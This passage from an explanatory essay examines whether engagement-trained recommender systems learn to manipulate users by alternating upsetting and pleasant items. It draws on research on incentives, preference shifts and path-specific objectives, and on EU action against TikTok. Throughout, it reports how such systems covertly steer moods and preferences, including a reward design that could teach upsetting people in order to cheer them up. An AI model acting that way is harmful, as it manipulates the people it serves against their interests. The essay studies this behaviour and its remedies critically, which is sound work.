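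Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise way to draw this distinction. They represent a system as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. D is the system's decision, U is its reward (they call it utility), and X is anything else that matters, such as the user's mood. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

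E[U if X were as d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

E is the expected value, given what the system knows when it decides. On the left, only X and its effects change, while everything else about the actual decision stays the same. This tests whether influencing X, by itself, affects the reward.

In the earlier mood example, an upsetting item followed by a pleasant one earns 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5 minutes, more than two pleasant items would, so a system that chooses both items at once will show that pair. Suppose the user still watches the upsetting item for 0.7 minutes but ends up in the mood a pleasant one would have left. They then watch the next item for only 1.0 minute, and the total falls to 1.7. The lost 0.8 minutes depended on the change of mood, so the system has an incentive to control the user's mood.

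A myopic ranker, by contrast, has no incentive to control the mood that the user takes into the next item, because its reward doesn't include what happens after the current one. The mood left by the previous item is already fixed when the ranker makes its choice. The ranker has what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive if every optimal policy would choose differently depending on the user's mood. Both kinds of system could produce the same alternating feed.

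Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive on X is possible exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision D through X to the utility U. In one of their examples, a recommender might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. If moods don't carry over from one post to the next, there is no such path through the user's mood. The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and it is only as accurate as the researchers' knowledge of what causes what.

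### When is it manipulation?

An incentive to manipulate isn't enough to call a system's behaviour manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues consider four criteria for defining manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They find difficulties with all four and don't settle on a definition.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. The criterion separates a regular pattern from an accident, such as an upsetting post shown while the system tries items at random. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) connects it with the idea that prohibited manipulative techniques are those used "purposefully". Carroll and colleagues suggest that researchers could test for intent by checking whether a system would change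 its policy if its actions had different effects. If a feed alternates between emotional highs and lows, they could retrain the system on people, real or simulated, who don't respond to that contrast. If it stopped alternating, it would have met this part of the test.

Covertness is how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to change them. Most users know that an app personalises their feed, but few could know that it had arranged posts by mood, and its engineers might not know either. A feed that used emotional swings would therefore nearly always count as covert. A person who chooses a thriller, by contrast, knows that it will frighten them and agrees to it, which is closer to persuasion. Asking users what they noticed wouldn't settle whether a feed was covert, since people can be wrong about how a system works, and a question about mood swings may prompt them to say they noticed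 some.

One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. For recommender systems in general, it is hard to say what "without it" means, because the alternative might be a chronological feed, a rival app or no app. For an alternating feed, a natural comparison is the same posts in random order. People might enjoy the alternating version more, as the readers of reordered film scripts did, but they might also stay longer and regret it. Researchers could ask them afterwards which session they would rather have had, though someone would still have to decide how to weigh their answer against their behaviour at the time.

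"Learned strategy" is a fair description if the alternation goes beyond what the written rules produce and disappears when the system is no longer rewarded for it. Calling it "manipulation" requires more, and the case is strongest when a system upsets people to increase their later engagement, they don't know it is doing so, and they would have preferred the shuffled feed. The case is much weaker for a myopic ranker that shows people something cheerful after bad news. Some researchers would count any intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues object that this would include software that orders maths exercises to help students learn more.

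### The people who set the reward

Critics can object that talk of a system's strategy hides the people responsible for it. People, not the model, chose to maximise watching time, approved the tests and earned money from the results. Molly Crockett, the senior author of the outrage study, likewise calls the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model" in the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*.

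The objection is right about responsibility. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for safety even when a system behaves in ways they didn't foresee. The word "intent" is particularly risky because a company could use it to suggest that its software acted alone.

Leaving out the learning would also hide how to fix the problem. Engineers can delete a rule they wrote to alternate moods, but if the model learned the pattern from its reward, deleting rules will do little, and the company has to change what it rewards or what the model can learn from. An accurate account would name both the people and the process, for example by saying that a company rewarded watch time and the model it trained learned to alternate moods.

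## What would remove the incentive, and at what cost?

Removing only the emotional swings from a feed would reduce engagement by no more than those swings add. In the example of 40 items, the user watched for 55.6 minutes with strict alternation and 47.8 with random order, so giving up alternation would shorten watching time by 14%. But that example assumed that people watch for 0.4 minutes longer after a change of mood. If the true figure is nearer 0.02 minutes, as the research on articles suggests, strict alternation gains only about 1% over random order. Remedies that reduce engagement much more than this do so because they also remove things that have little to do with mood.

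The most direct remedy is to stop ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. The share of untrustworthy material in the Facebook feeds also rose by 70%. Chronological ordering removes the incentive to alternate moods, but the mood of a feed will still alternate by chance.

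### Rewarding something other than engagement

A platform can keep its ranking system and add to the score a measure of what people say they want, as YouTube does with predicted survey answers. Five of the seven large platforms represented at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues drew on already used surveys about individual posts.

How large would the weight have to be? In the earlier mood example, alternation averages 1.25 minutes per item, against 1.0 for a pleasant feed. Suppose users rate pleasant items 1 and upsetting items 0, and each point is worth *w* minutes to the system. The pleasant feed then scores higher if

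1.0 + *w* > 1.25 + 0.5*w*, or *w* > 0.5

But the relief that makes people watch the pleasant item longer may also make them rate it higher. If they give it 1.6 after an upsetting item, *w* has to exceed 1.25. If they give it 2, the average rating is the same in both feeds, so no weight is large enough. Surveys about single items can therefore reward the same contrast that watching time does.

Asking people about a whole visit would avoid this problem, and some platforms ask returning users about their last session. But ranking changes rarely shift such broad measures by a detectable amount. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months.

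Surveys about single posts have weaknesses of their own. One platform told the workshop that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with their real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

Even so, such signals have changed what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether people would say a post was "worth your time" to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it trained a model on small signs of dislike, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Using the model in ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10% and raised the survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3%.

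Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and planned to use the answers in models that demote posts. In 2020 it found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be "bad for the world", so demoting them would work against engagement. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for how these models affected the amount people used Facebook.

Facebook and YouTube have measured the effects of quality scores, which rate a post without regard to who is viewing it. Facebook removed several of these scores, including those for clickbait, from the ranking of a random group of users. The group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users after a month, but was less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but rose above that of a comparison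 group within three months. Facebook also saw no lasting drop in engagement when it removed the weight on its angry reaction.

Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments to decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks. A company that judged the YouTube change on early watch time alone could have rejected it. Adding a survey or quality term to the ranking formula will therefore do little if managers still choose between versions of the formula by short-term engagement, because their choices can bring back what the term was meant to remove. Quality scores also don't measure the order of posts, so a system could still gain engagement by alternating between high-quality posts with different moods.

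Another approach is to rank posts by the values they express. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to rate posts from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values, including caring, tradition and pleasure. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score is the sum of its ratings multiplied by the weights. If a user sets caring to 1, pleasure to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for pleasure scores 4 − 1 = 3.

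In one experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds built from posts that X had recommended to them. One feed in each pair followed X's ranking, and the other was ranked by a value the participant had rated as important in a questionnaire. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much weight the ranking gave to different values. Those who changed one value recognised their own feed 73% of the time, and those who changed several did so 62% of the time.

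When people could adjust all 19 sliders, the order of their feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (rank correlation 0.06). The two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time. Ranking by values alone would discard nearly everything an engagement model had learned about order, including any tendency to alternate moods. It wouldn't remove accidental swings, because a post about a rescue and a post about a funeral can both express caring.

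Jahanbakhsh and colleagues didn't measure how reordering a feed affects engagement. Their participants came for a single session and were asked to tell two feeds apart, which is very different from deciding whether to keep scrolling. The researchers do cite early evidence that moving anti-democratic posts down a feed didn't measurably reduce engagement, but reordering the whole feed is a much larger change. They expect platforms to combine value scores with engagement scores. The more weight a platform gives to engagement, the more of the original incentive returns.

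### Keeping the system from steering its users

A company can keep its definition of a good post and instead try to limit how far its system changes people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a five-step method for limiting changes in users' preferences.

1. Collect records of the lists of items that existing systems showed people and what they chose from each list.
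2. Train a model to estimate how each user's preferences change. Nobody can observe preferences, so the researchers assume that people are more likely to choose an item the better it matches them. Training adjusts the estimates until they imply the choices that people made.
3. Use this model to simulate users of a new recommender before anyone deploys it. The recommender offers a list, the simulated user chooses, and the choice affects the next estimate of the user's preferences.
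4. Decide which changes to treat as safe. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points, the preferences a user starts with and those the user would develop if recommendations were random. They call the second kind "natural" shifts.
5. Train the recommender to choose items that the user would also have liked at both reference points.

With equal weights, the reward for an item *x* is

reward = (*x* · *u*) + (*x* · *u*₀) + (*x* · *u*ₙ)

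where *u* is the user's current preferences, *u*₀ the initial ones and *u*ₙ the natural ones. Each product measures how well the item matches those preferences. A recommender that turned a moderate into an extremist would still get a high score on the first term, but the extremist's favourite articles would do badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences could drift in ways that made their choices more predictable. The table shows the average total value of the items recommended over a simulated series, measured in each of the three ways.

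| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system earned the most engagement, but it did so by changing people so much that their former selves would, on balance, have disliked what they were choosing. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though few companies would consider a 30% drop small. The drop was 14% when they trained the recommenders on the learned model of users, as a company would probably have to, instead of on the "real" simulated users.

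To use this method against emotional swings, a company would estimate moods instead of preferences. The safe range could be the moods people would have if they saw the same items in random order. The model would have to infer mood from behaviour, and it could easily mistake boredom for sadness. A poorly chosen safe range would also do harm, because people change for good reasons as well as bad ones. Someone introduced to jazz by a recommender has moved away from both reference points and may be delighted about it.

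With *path-specific objectives*, designers don't have to decide which moods are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the kind of diagram used in the previous section to define control incentives. Some paths in the diagram pass through what they call delicate state, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are one example, and mood would be another. The system is still rewarded for its effects along other paths, but not for effects that pass through the delicate state.

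In one example, a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the program can push them into a river. An ordinary program pushes them. A program with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the program takes the short path.

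In the mood example, an upsetting item followed by a pleasant one would count as 1.7 minutes instead of 2.5, because the system gets no credit for the change of mood. Two pleasant items count as 2.0, so the system would show two pleasant items. This would reduce watching time by a fifth compared with alternating upsetting and pleasant items.

The same calculation could correct the tests that companies use to choose between versions of a feed. In the earlier example, version B, which had one upsetting item in ten, beat version A by 10.5 minutes to 10. Without credit for the change of mood, version B would score 0.7 + 1.0 + 8.0 = 9.7 minutes and lose. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in a simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues. In that simulation, selection among recommenders had made readers' interests change faster. Farquhar and colleagues scored each recommender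 as if it hadn't changed those interests. Interests then drifted more slowly, the predictions stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer.

Readers' interests still drifted. The simulation assumes that readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing an incentive makes people safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove.

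Measurement is an equally serious problem. An upsetting video changes the user's mood, but it also changes which topics they have seen, and that affects later watching both directly and through mood. Isolating the effect through mood would require observing the same person with their mood responding as if they had seen the topic and their watching otherwise responding as if they hadn't. No experiment can arrange this. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that calculating such effects over more than a single step requires further assumptions about how users work, so a company would be relying on a simulation.

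### Why a myopic ranker isn't enough

Rewarding only the next response would be much simpler. This removes the incentive for swings that require the system to give up engagement now to gain more later, but in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues it produced 24% less engagement than the long-horizon system.

It does nothing about swings that raise engagement immediately, like those in the 40-item example. A path-specific objective doesn't address these either, because the previous item has already affected the user's mood when the system chooses the next one. To address them, a company could permanently adopt the reward that ignores order, which the previous section described as a test for learning. Swings would then fall to roughly the level that the mix of items produces by chance.

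A myopic system can change people even without an incentive to do so. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, it shifted users towards the same preferences as the long-horizon system did, though less strongly. A company that removes the long horizon from training can also reintroduce it by using long A/B tests to choose between systems.

### Penalising the swings themselves

A company could also subtract a penalty from the score whenever the mood changes. This is easy once a model can label items as pleasant or upsetting, but the effect depends heavily on the details of the rule. The table shows what a myopic ranker would do under three rules in the 40-item example, where a change of mood raises watching time from 1.0 to 1.4 minutes.

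| Rule | After a pleasant item | After an upsetting item | Resulting feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Upsetting (1.4 against 1.0) | Pleasant (1.4 against 1.0) | Strict alternation |
| Subtract 0.5 for any change | Pleasant (1.0 against 0.9) | Upsetting (1.0 against 0.9) | The first mood continues indefinitely |
| Subtract 0.5 only for changes to upsetting | Pleasant (1.0 against 0.9) | Pleasant (1.4 against 1.0) | Pleasant items only |

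The second rule eliminates volatility, but somebody whose first video is upsetting will see only upsetting videos. The third rule avoids this by letting the feed recover freely from upsetting videos, but it hides bad news from people who want it. Each rule reduces watching time by about 28% compared with alternation.

The simulation by Jain and colleagues appears to show that a recommender can support emotional stability with a much smaller loss of engagement. Their system, ESMR, normally ranks videos by predicted engagement. After a user has had three or more days in a row of mainly negative or neutral emotion, a reinforcement-learning program takes over and earns extra reward for improving the user's mood. The researchers compared ESMR with ranking by engagement alone for 1,000 simulated users over 30 days.

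| Outcome | Engagement ranking | ESMR |
|---|---|---|
| Days in a negative emotional state | 5.22 | 2.14 |
| Users who swung between intense positive and negative states more than twice | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| Average engagement reward | 1,435.1 | 1,402.8 |

Volatility, measured as the standard deviation of each user's main emotion from day to day, fell by 37.8%, while engagement fell by only 2.25%.

These figures are weak evidence about real feelings, because the researchers inferred emotions from engagement. They grouped simulated days by behaviour and labelled each group. Days with many interactions and steady viewing became "happy", and days with little activity became "disappointed". A system that makes such users happier has largely made them more active, so it unsurprisingly kept most of its engagement. The emotion model's 98.3% accuracy has the same weakness, since it measures how well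 the model reproduces these labels.

Other results in the paper are less encouraging. In a separate comparison, users of the full system spent 14.98 days in negative states, compared with 15.45 for users of a version without the emotional reward, a difference of about half a day in a month. The measure of volatility is also too coarse to detect swings between items, because a feed could switch between delight and horror every 30 seconds and leave the user's main emotion the same every day.

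ESMR receives a bonus whenever a user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one, but no penalty when the user moves back. It therefore gets five bonuses from a user who becomes miserable and recovers five times, and none from a user who stays content. The program takes over only after three bad days, which limits the problem, but a long-horizon system that used the same reward at all times could learn to upset people in order to cheer them up. Subtracting an equal amount for each fall in mood would remove this incentive.

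Any penalty on emotional swings may also remove something people like. The readers of reordered film scripts preferred the alternating version, and most people would be annoyed if an algorithm smoothed out a thriller. A penalty that counts only changes from one item to the next can leave films and single videos alone, but it could still harm a drama released in one-minute episodes, or the feed of somebody who wants war reporting and football results in the same ten minutes. Crediting items without regard to order is milder, since it removes only the reward for producing more swings and leaves accidental ones in place.

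Users could also decide for themselves, for example by choosing a separate feed for heavy material, as in some of the designs from the workshops run by Milton and colleagues. But Cunningham and colleagues found that, apart from following accounts, typically only a few per cent of users at most use ranking controls. Defaults affect far more people. When Meta offered to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% of people chose to do so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. A calmer feed that people have to find in a menu would therefore help almost nobody, although it would cost the platform very little.

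### Discouraging long sessions

If the main harm is that users can't stop, designers could remove the system's incentive to prolong visits without removing the emotional swings. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a recommender with two parts. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use.

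The simulated users combine habit with planning, much like the impulsive and reflective selves described earlier. For each possible action, such a user calculates

value = β × (value from planning) + (1 − β) × (value from habit)

so a low β produces someone who mostly acts on habit. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With a recommender that only maximised engagement, users who found most of the content addictive usually ended up choosing it compulsively. Adding the part that discourages use reduced this, but over time many users left the platform altogether.

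Two changes made moderate use more stable. The researchers made the part that seeks engagement learn more slowly, which gave the other part time to adapt. They also let each response train both parts. They claim the final version reduced addictive behaviour without sacrificing engagement, but their paper gives no figures for either, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

The simulation doesn't model moods, and its remedy would discourage emotional swings only if they lengthen sessions. A swing that brought people back for a short visit every hour could avoid the penalty. The users who left also matter commercially, because a company that discourages long visits may lose some customers to a rival that doesn't.

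### What the law can reach

Few companies will accept such losses alone, which is one reason to consider a rule that binds all of them. In the EU, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes three sets of preliminary findings that the European Commission issued against TikTok in 2026. The Commission objected to the app's addictive design in February, its protection of minors in July, and the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed in November.

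The February findings focused on features anyone can see, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system. Checking whether an app has adapted its recommender enough is much harder than checking whether it still has infinite scroll.

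The November findings bear more directly on learned strategies. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the system treats watching or liking a video as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same, even when the video is about weight loss or body image. This can happen without anyone writing a rule about sadness. The Commission's complaint that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk arising from how its recommender works doesn't depend on anyone having intended the result. So in the Commission's view, EU law already covers learned patterns as well as named features.

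No court has confirmed that view, and the case was still at the preliminary stage in mid-November 2026. TikTok disputes the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), so the maximum fine could be about $11 billion. A decision may take a while, since more than a year passed between the preliminary findings against X and the formal ruling (Jacobs, *Europe is coming after infinite scroll*).

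In the United States, states have sued TikTok over addictive design that allegedly harms children's mental health, and Meta also faces scrutiny in court. These cases can reveal evidence that researchers rarely get. The figures on hidden like counts, for example, come from an internal Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit. Plaintiffs who wanted to challenge emotional alternation would need similar records to show that the pattern existed and caused harm.

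*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) argues for binding design rules rather than quick fixes. A rule against autoplay or infinite scroll would be simple to enforce and would give users more chances to stop, but a feed could still alternate moods without either feature. A rule about harmful patterns could cover this alternation if regulators could measure it and had evidence of harm.

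The TikTok case, however, involves one sad video after another, and the obvious fix of spacing them out could make emotional swings more frequent.
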